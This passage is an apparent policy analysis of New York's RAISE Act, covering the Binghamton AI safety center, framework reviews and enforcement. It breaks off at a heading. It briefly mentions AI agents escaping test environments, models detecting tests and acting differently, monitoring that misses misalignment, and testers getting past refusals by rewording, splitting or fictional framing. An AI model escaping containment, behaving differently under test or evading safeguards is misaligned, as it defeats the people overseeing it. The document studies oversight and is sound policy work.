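The developers' payments will fund the work on the RAISE Act, but the department cannot charge developers until the Act takes effect in January, so it has presumably used other money for the preparations. DIGIT may also have many other duties. Hochul's original proposal described it as the "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that it would coordinate state policy on social media, algorithmic pricing, AI-generated performers and chatbots, and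 that the announcement gave no details of its structure or authority. The developers' payments can cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so the state will have to fund any other duties with other money.

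## What the Binghamton center is and what it can test

The RAISE Act does not let DIGIT run a developer's model, so if New York wants to test one itself, the center will probably do the testing. The center has money, scientists and access to a supercomputer, but no legal right to see anything a company keeps private.

### Legal form and leadership

The center is part of Binghamton University. SUNY announced in January that $30 million from Tom Secunda and other donors was "establishing" the center. SUNY cited no statute or executive order, but universities often set up research centers without either.

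The state budget may pay for some of it. SUNY's announcement included a further $25 million for capital costs. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, from early 2026, calls this a "proposed" investment by the governor and the legislature, and says the university was still seeking state money for a permanent building. The gift pays for the center's leaders, researchers and research. By November the center also had operating and capital support from the state, according to FingerLakes1's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), which gives no amount.

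State funding alone would not give the center power over companies, and a university has no general power to demand a model, a document or an interview. That could change, and Hochul said at the launch that she would soon outline proposals to expand the state's AI safety laws, News 12 reported.

The center's two interim co-directors both work for private universities outside SUNY. Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research and wants to ensure that AI "will do no harm", according to Keswani (2026), in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*.

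The center's researchers will stay at their own universities and institutes and use Empire AI's computers from there, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). That makes them closer to affiliates than employees, although Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reported that the center will "employ" about 80 scientists. The $30 million gift could hardly pay for that many. Spread over five years, it comes to $75,000 a year for each scientist, with nothing left for other costs.

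This arrangement lets the center draw on far more expertise than Binghamton could hire in a year. It also complicates any deal with a company. Before lending the center an unreleased model, a developer would want to know which people at which universities could use it, and who would be responsible if it leaked.

### How the plan changed

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Foundational research into the safety, security and transparency of AI | Research, plus independent testing of the most advanced models |
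| Researchers | A team to be recruited through a national search | More than 80 scientists around the state, plus national recruiting |
| Leaders | None yet | Two interim co-directors |
| Public role | Confidence in AI, especially in the public sector | Evidence for policy, and help for DIGIT with safety frameworks |

The January plan did mention testing, mostly in the words of the main donor, Secunda, who hoped for research that could "test systems, measure performance" and explain how advanced models behave in practice. But Binghamton University's page about the center does not list testing companies' models among the main aims, which are technical innovation in AI safety and security, recruitment, and close ties with Empire AI.

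The faculty projects the university used to illustrate the center's work also had little to do with catastrophic risk. They included detecting AI-generated images, tracking hate speech online, reducing clickbait and building robots to help people with impaired vision.

The November research agenda is closer to the concerns of the RAISE Act. According to FingerLakes1, it covers AI systems that act on their own, biosecurity, hardware security, and ways to understand how models work and align them with their intended goals. It also includes formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets a precise specification. Researchers have long done this for small, critical pieces of software, but it is much harder for a whole language model, partly because nobody can write down precisely what "safe" behavior would be in every conversation.

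The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 happened between the two plans and may partly explain the change. According to Hell Gate, Morrisett gave two examples of the center's research: finding ways to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments, as they did in that hack, and working out how best to evaluate the safeguards companies put on their models.

The center could start on the first of these without any company's help. Researchers could build a sealed environment, put a freely available model inside it, tell the model to try to get out, and then fix any weakness it finds. But an environment that contains a weaker model may not contain a stronger one.

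### What is operating now

Hochul "launched" the center on 10 November, but Hell Gate reported the next day that it was due to launch by the new year. Both descriptions are reasonable because the center has leaders and money but is still deciding what to work on.

Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* describes plans for an invitation-only meeting with researchers, officials and industry partners from 12 to 14 November. On 23 November the university published news of a conference, presumably the same one, that had gathered experts to "sharpen focus" for the center. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, the university described the center as "quickly gaining momentum". The center's planned temporary home is a building on Vestal Parkway.

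None of these accounts names a frontier model that the center has tested or a developer that has agreed to give it special access. This is unsurprising only weeks after the launch. Until the center has such an agreement, it can test only what is open to any outside researcher.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

If the center wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, what it can find out depends heavily on what the developer lets it see.

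At the lowest level of access, testers use **the public product** through an ordinary account or a paid connection for software developers. They can ask dangerous questions, see whether the model refuses, and try to get around a refusal by rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or presenting it as fiction. They need no special permission, but the company's terms of use may forbid some of these tests, and the company may close their accounts.

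At this level, testers see the model and its safeguards together. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters may block a question or an answer. Testers can therefore learn little from a refusal about what the model could answer without these safeguards.

Testers can also fail to break safeguards that an attacker could break. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1 in 200 chance of working, testers who try it 300 times have a 22% chance of never succeeding (0.995^300 ≈ 0.22). An attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can also change the product overnight, and then nobody can repeat the test.

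A developer can instead give testers a version with safeguards removed, so they can measure the dangerous ability itself. The developer trains this version to follow instructions without refusing and switches off the filters. If it answers 70 of 100 difficult virology questions and the public version answers 3, the model has the knowledge and the safeguards are blocking most of the answers. If the version without safeguards answers only 5, the safeguards matter much less, at least for that test.

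The model still runs on the company's computers, so the company can watch the tests. The testers must also trust that they are testing the same underlying model the public uses. Models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, which is hard to spot from the answers alone.

With **the model's weights**, testers can run the model on their own machines without the company watching. They can train it a little further to see whether this brings out an ability that questions missed, or how easily someone could remove its refusals. They can also study the model's internal calculations, which might show that it detected a test even though its answer gives no sign of this. They can keep an exact copy so that another team can check their results.

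Companies that keep their weights secret have good reason not to hand them over, because a thief who copied them could use the model indefinitely without the company's filters. A compromise is to let researchers run some of these experiments on the company's own computers. The center can study models with published weights as closely as it likes, but few of the most capable models are among them.

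**Company records and staff** can show whether a developer kept its promises, which even complete access to a model cannot. An outsider needs the test logs to confirm that a promised test took place, and probably needs to talk to the people who ran it. Records can also show how the company uses unreleased models internally, how often its monitoring misses bad behavior, and which staff warnings managers overruled.

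*New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) says the center would check AI companies' work "instead of taking their word". If the center had access only to the public product, it could check only part of that work. It might disprove a claim that a model always refuses to discuss nerve agents by getting the model to discuss them once, but it could not confirm that the company had spent three months testing the model for that danger.

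### Where Empire AI's computers help

| What testers have | Where the model runs | How much Empire AI's computers help |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The company's computers | A little, for generating attacks and grading answers |
| Version with safeguards removed | Usually the company's computers | A little, for the same tasks |
| Weights | The testers' computers | A great deal |
| Records and staff | No model needed | Hardly at all |

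Hochul said the center's scientists would have the highest computing power "anywhere outside the private sector", according to Hell Gate. That seems doubtful given the supercomputers at the federal government's national laboratories, but Empire AI does have far more computing power than a typical university department.

Empire AI's first machine, Alpha, is at the University at Buffalo. The second, Beta, has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models and 40 times its capacity for running them, according to Empire AI's *Who We Are*. The capacity for running models matters more to a tester, because most evaluations run a finished model many times. A test with 500 tasks, each repeated 20 times to average out chance, needs 10,000 runs, and each run may last for hours if the model is acting as an agent.

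Large models also need a lot of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so holding the weights alone would require at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most professors can't afford that many chips, but a shared supercomputer can easily provide them.

Building a frontier model takes far more computing power than examining one. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing a useful 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about eight years to reach the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. A center with such a cluster could closely examine a large model that someone else had trained, but it could not train an up-to-date substitute for a model that a company refused to share.

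The center will also have to share Empire AI's computers with other research projects. More than 300 projects were queued to use Beta, and Empire AI expects to finish its permanent facility, Gamma, only by the end of 2027. Binghamton alone had ten approved projects on Alpha, according to Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026). If a company offered two weeks of access before a release, the center could spend much of that time waiting in the queue. It would need either priority on the machines or a reserved share, and the accounts of the launch mention neither.

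### Access by agreement

The center needs a company's consent to test anything beyond public products and published weights. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its preparations for advanced AI, said of AI companies in January, as quoted by The Decoder. Brundage had just founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits.

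AVERI has proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for such work. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, roughly what the leading laboratories already allowed, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). If Binghamton had only a public account, it would be near the bottom of any such scale, however good its scientists.

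Two of the biggest developers have since given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights.

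OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is useful, but it makes the companies look more closely supervised than they are. A bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination when it likes. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably decide not to renew the arrangement.

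Even so, METR's work shows how much this kind of access can reveal. In October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

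A tester in Binghamton with an ordinary account could not have reached METR's conclusion, because the monitoring it concerned is part of how Anthropic runs its own systems. A version of the model without safeguards would not have helped much either, because METR had to see information that the company had withheld.

Even with deep access, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and it judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

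A company would have some reasons to sign a similar agreement with Binghamton. A favorable report from scientists at several universities would carry weight with the public, and the RAISE Act's exemption for models shared for evaluation removes one obstacle. The center's computers would also make any tests on published weights cheaper for the company.

A company might hesitate mainly because the center will also help DIGIT review safety frameworks. A developer might worry that anything it showed the researchers in confidence would reach its regulator, even unintentionally. It would probably ask for written rules separating the two jobs. The company might also offer Binghamton the narrower terms that Anthropic gives its other evaluators, which academics whose careers depend on publishing could find hard to accept.

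### How independent is the center?

Hochul justified the center by arguing that the stakes are too high to take AI companies at their word. For that purpose, the center is independent if the companies do not control its tests. The funding is reassuring on this point because the named donor made his fortune at Bloomberg, not at a big AI laboratory, and the announced budget does not depend on fees from the developers whose models the center would test.

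The other donors are harder to assess because SUNY's January announcement does not name them. It credits the $30 million to a group "led by" Secunda, while Binghamton's FAQ attributes the whole sum to him. Readers of the center's reports would want to know if another donor held a large stake in an AI company.

Secunda, the center's main donor, also chairs the board of Empire AI, which the center relies on for computing. Empire AI's *Governance* lists Wing, one of the center's interim leaders, as Columbia's representative on that board. It also lists a technology executive and a member from the investment firm B Capital.

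The two organizations have also publicly linked themselves. Binghamton's account of the gift described the center as part of the Empire AI project. In June 2026, Empire AI's *Press Releases* (2026) listed the center's launch first among the updates on its own progress.

Empire AI's priorities are a more realistic worry than a lenient verdict on a company's model, which nothing here shows that Secunda or Empire AI would want. Empire AI exists to expand AI research in New York, and its board could influence which projects get computing time. SUNY calls Secunda the board's "independent" chair, but this probably means that he does not represent a member university, and it doesn't establish that he is independent of the center he funds.

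The state also has mixed interests. It regulates frontier developers, pays for part of the center, and wants AI research and jobs, a tension that Hell Gate put in its headline. A governor courting a developer's investment might find it awkward if the center's findings embarrassed that company. A finding that the RAISE Act was too weak might also embarrass Hochul in particular, because she negotiated the weaker version. The state's capital funding has already come with one harmless condition, which is that Binghamton agreed to rebrand itself to match SUNY's name and logo more closely.

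The center's researchers may have ties to AI companies. The center plans to work with industry, and its first summit was to include industry partners. Many academics who understand frontier models well have taken grants from AI companies, consulted for them or worked at them, so a rule excluding all of these academics could leave the center short of expertise.

Universities can also acquire such ties without paying much attention. The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that several universities had inadvertently been part of an advertising campaign against the RAISE Act, which warned that the bill would "stifle job growth". None of them had commented when the article appeared. It also reported that OpenAI and its competitors had increasingly been courting academic institutions to join research groups. A professor at one of those universities may have had no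 part in the campaign and may not have known about it.

The center has some protection against pressure. Its affiliated scientists keep their jobs at other institutions, so neither Secunda nor the governor can easily dismiss them, and many presumably have tenure. Universities also commonly require researchers to disclose outside financial interests. But the public learns little from disclosures to a university office, and 80 people at different institutions will work under different rules.

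The center's FAQ does not include a shared conflict-of-interest policy. An obvious first step would be to name every donor and to list, in each report on a model, the authors' financial ties to the developer and its rivals. The center could also publish the terms of its access to the model, including any right the company has to redact or delay the report. Readers could then tell whether the company had a chance to remove an unwelcome result.

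## How the center is to help review safety frameworks

According to coverage of the launch, the center's researchers are to help review developers' safety frameworks. This is the only link between the center and the RAISE Act that the coverage reports. So far this role is a stated plan that the Act doesn't mention, and no written agreement or procedure for the reviews has been found.

### The evidence for the link

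The day after the launch, Hell Gate reported, without attribution, that companies would have to submit safety frameworks to the state from January and that researchers at the center would assess them too. FingerLakes1's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* reported that the center will work with DIGIT "at the state's request". A summary in Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* says the researchers will test and evaluate "advanced AI systems and safety frameworks", and does not mention DIGIT. All three outlets were covering the same announcement by Hochul, so their reports probably don't independently confirm one another.

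"At the state's request" could mean that the state has already asked for help and the center now has a standing job. It could also mean that the center will help whenever DIGIT asks, which might be for every framework or for none.

Hell Gate uses the word "submit," but the Act requires large developers only to publish their frameworks. The state may be planning a rule that requires them to submit the documents, or Hell Gate may have used the word loosely. The difference matters little for the public version, which anyone at the center can download.

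Binghamton University's own pages add little. The center's FAQ, which the university wrote before the November launch, says the center will work with public-sector partners on projects that fit its "mission of ethical AI". Its four pillars of research are safety and security, transparency and interpretability, repeatable science, and values alignment, and they do not include reviewing frameworks. *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* lists four titles, including those for the launch and the November conference, and none announces an agreement with DIGIT.

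Morrisett's two examples of the center's research don't include work for DIGIT either. The project on evaluating companies' safeguards would be very useful to someone reviewing a framework, but it is research on methods and doesn't commit the center to reviewing particular companies.

DIGIT and the center may have an agreement that they haven't published. If they don't, either could drop the plan without breaking the Act.

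The Act does not clearly require DIGIT to review frameworks itself. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) says that DIGIT "shall review" developers' incident reports, but the Act's sections on frameworks and reporting don't tell it to do the same for frameworks. DIGIT's general job of implementing the Act surely allows it to read them, and it can apparently decide how closely.

### What "assess" could mean

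A reviewer who assesses a framework could be doing any of three jobs, and they need very different resources.

| Job | What the reviewer needs | Do the launch reports support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the framework covers what the Act requires | The published framework and the Act | Probably, as part of any assessment |
| Judge whether the company's methods are scientifically sound | Specialists, details of the company's tests and perhaps the unredacted text | Yes, this is the most natural reading |
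| Test whether the model behaves as the framework says | Access to the right version of the model | Only indirectly |

A lawyer at DIGIT could do most of the checking of a framework's contents without the center. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the ten topics to check, and the lawyer would go through them one at a time.

Review is difficult because a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. If a company writes only that it "consults outside experts where appropriate", it mentions third parties but leaves out which risks the experts examine, when they do so and what happens if they object. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) describes a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a protocol is something people can follow. A scientist could therefore help DIGIT by judging whether another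 laboratory could carry out the procedure from the description.

The center could probably help most with judging the science in a framework, which means assessing whether the company's tests would detect a dangerous model and whether its safeguards would then work. DIGIT would need biologists for one part of a framework, security engineers for another, and people who understand how language models behave under testing for nearly all of it. The center's November research agenda covers much of this expertise, so the center plans to recruit roughly the right people.

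However, the Act doesn't require a framework to be scientifically sound. In the signing memo quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul said that developers would publish frameworks with "standardized criteria", but the final text standardizes only the topics they cover. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it and still comply, as long as it explained the threshold in detail.

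The center may have more influence through the standards it writes than through its reviews. FingerLakes1 reported that the center will develop tools, measurements and standards for assessing advanced models. One of the ten topics is how a developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices". A test method from Binghamton wouldn't automatically count as any of these. But if a national standards body adopted it, every large developer's framework would have to address it, even if only by explaining why the company did something else.

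Testing a model can check a framework's claims about what the model does. It applies most directly to capability thresholds, safeguards and the risk that a model used in-house will get around oversight. Most of the other topics, such as internal governance and incident response, concern what the company does, which a reviewer can't check by testing the model.

Neither Telecompaper nor Hell Gate reports that the center will test models in order to check companies' frameworks, although Telecompaper's summary mentions systems and frameworks together. The center could test models for research and review frameworks for DIGIT as separate tasks.

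### A worked example

An invented commitment, simpler than a real company's would be, shows what each job can and can't establish:

> Before releasing a new model, we will give our 200-question virology test to a version without safeguards. If that version scores 60% or more, we will not release the model until our filters block at least 99% of harmful biology requests in our own tests.

A reviewer checking the contents would find a capability threshold, a safeguard and a rule connecting them, all of which the Act requires. But the commitment applies only before a release, and the Act also requires a framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. Unless another passage deals with internal use, the framework is incomplete. The reviewer would also check what happens when the company updates an existing model, and which executives must sign off on the result.

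Once the company releases a model, the reviewer can compare the framework with the transparency report. If the report doesn't mention the virology test, the reviewer may have found a broken promise without testing the model. If the report gives a score of 64% and says the filters passed, the two documents agree, although the company wrote both.

A scientific reviewer would start by asking why the threshold is 60%. Suppose trained virologists average 45% on the same questions. A model that scored 58% would then outscore the experts, and the company could still release it with no filters. The reviewer would presumably recommend a lower threshold.

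Chance also affects the score. If the 200 questions are a fair sample of the subject, a score of 57% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the model's true ability could easily be above the line. A careful framework would require more questions when a score is close to the line, or count any score above 50% as a pass.

The reviewer might also doubt that answering virology questions shows whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. A better experiment would give one group of beginners the model and another only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that needs similar skills. This would also fit the Act, which doesn't count information that people can already find elsewhere. But it would cost far more than a list of questions and could take months. The company could reasonably use the questions as a first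 screen, as long as the threshold was low enough to catch models that needed a closer look.

To make these judgments, the reviewer would need to know how experts scored and to see at least some of the questions. The company may have redacted this information or never put it in the framework.

Now suppose the center's researchers test the filters by sending 1,000 harmful biology requests to the public product, which blocks 960 of them, or 96%. The company promised 99% in its own tests. Bad luck could not plausibly explain the difference, but the center's requests may have been harder than the company's. The result would be a good reason to doubt the filters, but it would not prove that the company had broken its commitment.

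To check the 60% threshold, the center would need the version without safeguards. Only the company's records could show whether the company had run the virology test before the release.

The company could also change the commitment, and it would have thirty days to publish the change. Suppose it raises the threshold from 60% to 75% on 1 March, releases a model without the filters on 10 March after the model scored 70%, and publishes the change on 30 March. For the twenty days after the release, the model would seem to break the company's published rule. Whether the release violated the Act would depend on which version of the framework bound the company on 10 March, and the Act does not make clear which version that was. At a minimum, a reviewer would need dated copies of every version, which DIGIT or the center could start keeping in January at almost no cost.

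### Access to the full text

The center can review the public version of a framework without anyone's permission, but redactions may cover the details a scientific reviewer most wants, such as how a filter works or which questions a test contains. Companies have a legitimate reason to hide some of these details, because an attacker could use them.

The rulemaking section published by the New York State Senate suggests that DIGIT could require developers, by rule, to send it their frameworks. The Act permits redactions when a developer "publishes" a document but doesn't mention them for documents that go only to DIGIT. A rule could therefore arguably require unredacted frameworks, though developers would probably contest that reading.

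DIGIT and the center would also need their own confidentiality terms before the full text could go to Binghamton, because the Act's clause on sharing reports with other government bodies does not mention frameworks. Those terms would have to work for scientists at many institutions, including private ones. It might be simpler to have a few named reviewers read the full text at DIGIT's offices without taking copies.

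If DIGIT may share the quarterly summaries of internal risks with the center, they could also help a reviewer check whether a company's account of how it manages those risks matches what the company has found.

### Conflicts of interest

The center has an interest in staying on good terms with developers even if none of them funds it. A company might well refuse to let the center's scientists test its next model if they had criticized its framework, so reviewers who hoped to test that model could be tempted to be lenient.

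That access would create a different problem. Suppose a developer lets the center test a model in confidence, and the center's scientists find that the model's filters fail badly on requests in Spanish. A month later, DIGIT asks the same scientists whether the developer's framework is sound. They would have to ignore what they know, break the developer's confidence, or decline the review.

With more than 80 scientists, the center could assign different people to testing and reviewing. But only a few of them are likely to know much about any one subject, such as virology, and some of those may have worked for the developer or a rival. A scientist who consults for one AI company shouldn't read another's unredacted framework. The center could ask for declarations of interest before each review and bring in specialists from outside New York when too many of its own had to step aside.

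### The effect of a review

The Act makes DIGIT responsible for carrying out the law and gives the center's opinion no weight, so DIGIT could ignore the center's advice. A developer could often ignore DIGIT as well, because the Act does not expressly empower DIGIT to order changes to a framework. A poor review would not delay a company's registration either.

The simplest kind of review, checking that a framework covers all ten topics, could have the most direct legal effect. A careful reader can find a missing topic, and a company that leaves one out has failed to publish a compliant document. The attorney general can seek a penalty for that under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). It takes a virologist to find that a framework relies on a useless virology test, and the company may still have complied if the framework covers all ten topics.

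DIGIT could still send a scientific criticism to the company and ask for a response. A company that had simply made a mistake, such as ignoring the margin of error on a test, might fix it without argument. If the center found the same weakness in several frameworks, DIGIT could propose a rule requiring developers to publish more about their test methods or, from 2028, recommend a change to the Act in its annual report.

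### Would the reviews be public?

The Act does not require DIGIT or the center to publish reviews of frameworks. The center could publish its own analysis of the public versions, unless it had agreed with DIGIT not to.

The case for publishing is strong. The center could put every company's threshold for biological weapons side by side, which would show whether one developer was much more permissive than the rest. Other scientists could check the center's reasoning, and companies would have a reason to fix weak commitments even where the law did not require it. Publication would also give some protection against reviewers who were too friendly to a company, because outsiders could see what those reviewers had missed.

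The main argument against publishing the center's reviews is that detailed criticism of a safeguard might help someone get around it. Companies might also put less in their frameworks if they expected public criticism of every detail, although the Act limits how vague they can be. The center could address most of these concerns by giving the company time to fix any dangerous weakness before publishing its review of the framework's public text, and by sending DIGIT a separate confidential note on anything too sensitive to print. If all the reviews stay private, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DIGIT asked for the center's advice or followed it.

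## Whether the center's findings can support enforcement

The center's findings could help the attorney general bring a case under the RAISE Act, but to win a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that a large developer had broken one of the Act's rules. Those rules mostly concern what the company publishes, reports and promises, so proof that a model is dangerous would not be enough.

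### Who can sue, and for what

Section 1427 of the Act lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer for four kinds of violation. A test at Binghamton would support some of these cases much more than others.

| Violation | What a test could show | What else the attorney general would need |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a document that meets the Act's requirements | Very little | The document, or proof that the company never produced it |
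| Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | That a claim about the model is wrong | Proof that the error matters, and an answer to any defense of good faith |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | That the model is capable of what it allegedly did | Proof that the incident happened and that the company knew enough to report it |
| Breaking its own framework | That the model crosses a danger threshold, or that a safeguard fails | Usually the company's records |

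The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The Act has no rule for counting violations. If a company makes the same false claim in a transparency report, a blog post and a letter to DIGIT, the attorney general could argue that it committed three violations and owes up to $7 million. The company would answer that repeating one claim is a single violation.

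DIGIT cannot seek these penalties, and its own daily fine for registration failures does not depend on how a model performs in a test.

Neither private citizens nor the center can sue under the Act. A person injured by a model could still sue under other law, such as negligence, and might use a report from Binghamton as evidence. Under the Act, a developer can still argue that another person or factor caused the harm. That argument would do little against a charge of making a false statement, because the attorney general would not have to prove that the statement hurt anyone.

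### Court orders

Section 1427 mentions only money, while other New York laws provide more remedies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*, part of the state's law on AI companions, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and seek up to $15,000 a day. At that rate, the operator of a companion chatbot could owe more after 67 days than a frontier developer's maximum for a first violation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547*, from another article of the same code, adds damages, restitution and the surrender of profits.

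Attorney General Letitia James may have another way to get a court order. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which she used in the civil fraud case against Donald Trump, lets the attorney general seek orders against a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, so James could argue that repeated violations of the Act qualify.

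The attorney general can probably use section 63(12) of the Executive Law to enforce the RAISE Act, because that section covers illegal business conduct in general, but no court has decided the question. A developer would argue that the legislature did not intend this. Another article of the General Business Law treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12), but the RAISE Act has no such clause, and lawmakers removed the June 2025 bill's provision for court orders.

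Even if James won, any court order would have to address the illegal conduct. A judge could plausibly tell a company to correct a misleading report. Ordering it to withdraw the model would be much harder to justify, because the Act does not make it illegal to release a dangerous model.

### The ASSET Unit

The attorney general's ASSET Unit will lead these cases. According to StateScoop, the unit will focus on consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, and will also develop policy proposals. Of these areas, only cybersecurity is close to the catastrophic risks the Act covers. The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, comes from the office's Economic Justice Division, whose work includes consumer fraud. That experience is good preparation for a case about a misleading safety claim, but the unit would need outside help to judge whether a virology test was sound.

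The center's announced link is with DIGIT, and neither StateScoop nor EconoTimes mentions the center in its report on the unit. Hochul cannot commit James to using the center, because the attorney general does not answer to the governor. James's office could still ask a scientist in Binghamton for help, as it could ask an expert anywhere else.

### From a finding to a penalty

Suppose the center finds that a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The argument that New York can therefore penalize the developer has five premises:

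1. The Act covers the developer and the model.
2. The finding shows that the developer broke a legal duty, and not only that the model is dangerous.
3. The finding lawfully reaches the attorney general.
4. The finding stands up as evidence.
5. The law provides a remedy.

### Coverage

A finding that a model is dangerous may not support enforcement, because the model may fall below the Act's computing threshold, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have. A better test would not solve this, because testers cannot tell from a model's answers how many operations its developer used to train it. The developer may also be too small for the attorney general to fine.

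For many flagship models, though, there will be little dispute that the act applies. The company will have registered and published a transparency report for the model, and it would be awkward to tell a court that it wasn't required to do either. If the company did dispute coverage, the attorney general could demand its training records during the lawsuit.

### Danger and breach

The argument is weakest here, because a frightening test result may describe a company that has complied with every rule.

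A lack of due care is not one of the four violations in section 1427. James might point to the New York State Legislature's findings at the start of the amending bill, according to which collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But those findings explain why lawmakers acted, and a court would be unlikely to read them as creating a fifth violation.

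James would do better to compare the finding with the company's own statements. If the company promised in its framework never to release a model with this capability without filters, and then released this one without them, it has broken the framework. If it stated in its transparency report that the model lacks the capability, that statement may be false.

The attorney general does not have to prove that a company's false statement was a lie. The exemption in section 1421, as published by the New York State Senate, covers statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely believed its claim but had no sensible basis for it could still be liable. The Act does not specify who has to prove reasonableness, but a court would probably expect the company to do so because it would be claiming the exemption.

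A test can contradict a specific claim such as "our filters block 99% of harmful requests", but almost none could contradict a vague one such as "we take a responsible approach to biological risk". A careful lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish fewer numbers, although the Act requires large developers to summarize their assessments and results.

The timing of the center's results also matters. Suppose a company makes a reasonable claim in March and the center sends it contrary results in June. The Act does not expressly require the company to correct the March claim, but if the company repeated it in July, it would struggle to show that the claim was still reasonable. The center could therefore affect a company's legal position just by sending it the results and recording the date.

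### How a finding reaches the attorney general

The ASSET Unit can read any finding the center publishes. The center could also write directly to James's office, or tell DIGIT, which could refer the matter.

The Act's incident-reporting channel, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, is less suitable because most test results are not critical safety incidents.

A confidentiality agreement could block the informal routes. To get access to an unreleased model, the center may have to promise not to share its results without the company's permission. Volunteering the results to James's office could then break that agreement.

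However, a private confidentiality agreement does not normally defeat a valid subpoena, and many such agreements make an exception for one. The RAISE Act contains no subpoena power, but section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas while investigating illegal business conduct. Once a lawsuit begins, either side can also demand documents and testimony under the ordinary rules of civil procedure. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

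The more serious difficulty is practical, because if a developer lent the center a model and the test results ended up in a lawsuit, other developers might refuse to lend theirs. The attorney general could reduce that risk by subpoenaing the developer's own test logs instead. Those logs are better evidence of what the developer knew, and the center would not have to hand over anything it had learned in confidence.

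### Proving it in court

A report from the center would generally not be enough on its own, because it would be inadmissible hearsay unless an exception applied. One of the scientists who ran the test would probably have to testify. The developer's lawyers could then ask about the methods, the scientist's ties to rival companies, and the state's support for the center. They might also point out that the attorney general's office normally represents state universities. None of this would bar the testimony, but it could make the center look less independent.

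Under the *Frye* standard, New York courts also require the method behind novel scientific evidence to be generally accepted by scientists in the relevant field. Federal judges assess reliability more directly and treat general acceptance as only one factor. Evidence from a sound but very new method can therefore be harder to get admitted in a New York court than in a federal one.

Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is new, and evaluators can get different results by rewording a question or giving the model better tools. A developer could fairly argue that scientists have no generally accepted way to test whether a chatbot would enable an amateur to make a virus.

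The developer could also cite *People v. Williams*, a 2020 case in which New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting results from DNA software that the city medical examiner's office had developed and controlled. The court wanted support for the software from scientists with no professional interest in its acceptance. The center would invite the same challenge if it kept its test questions and scoring secret. It might have good reason to hide questions about biological weapons, but it could let a few outside laboratories repeat the test in confidence.

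How much this matters depends on what the attorney general has to prove. If a company says its model always refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, one transcript of the model explaining it could disprove the claim. A tester would have to explain how the transcript was produced and a chemist would have to confirm that the answer was correct, but neither would need a novel method. Measuring how often a filter fails takes only ordinary statistics if the test requests are a fair sample. The *Frye* problem is most serious for broader conclusions, such as that a model gives "expert-level" assistance.

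New York judges separately consider whether an expert applied an accepted method properly in the case at hand, so the center would need to have saved the exact requests, the settings, the model version and every answer. These records are especially important for a public product, because the developer may have changed it long before the trial.

The center's scientists could also help without testifying. They could advise the ASSET Unit on which records to demand, what to ask the company's engineers under oath, and whether the answers made sense. The attorney general would then prove the case with the company's own documents, and nobody would have to defend the center's test in court. This advice is probably the most useful help the center could give the attorney general. Giving it requires no special legal status, so staff at METR or professors at any university could do it too.

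### The size of the penalty

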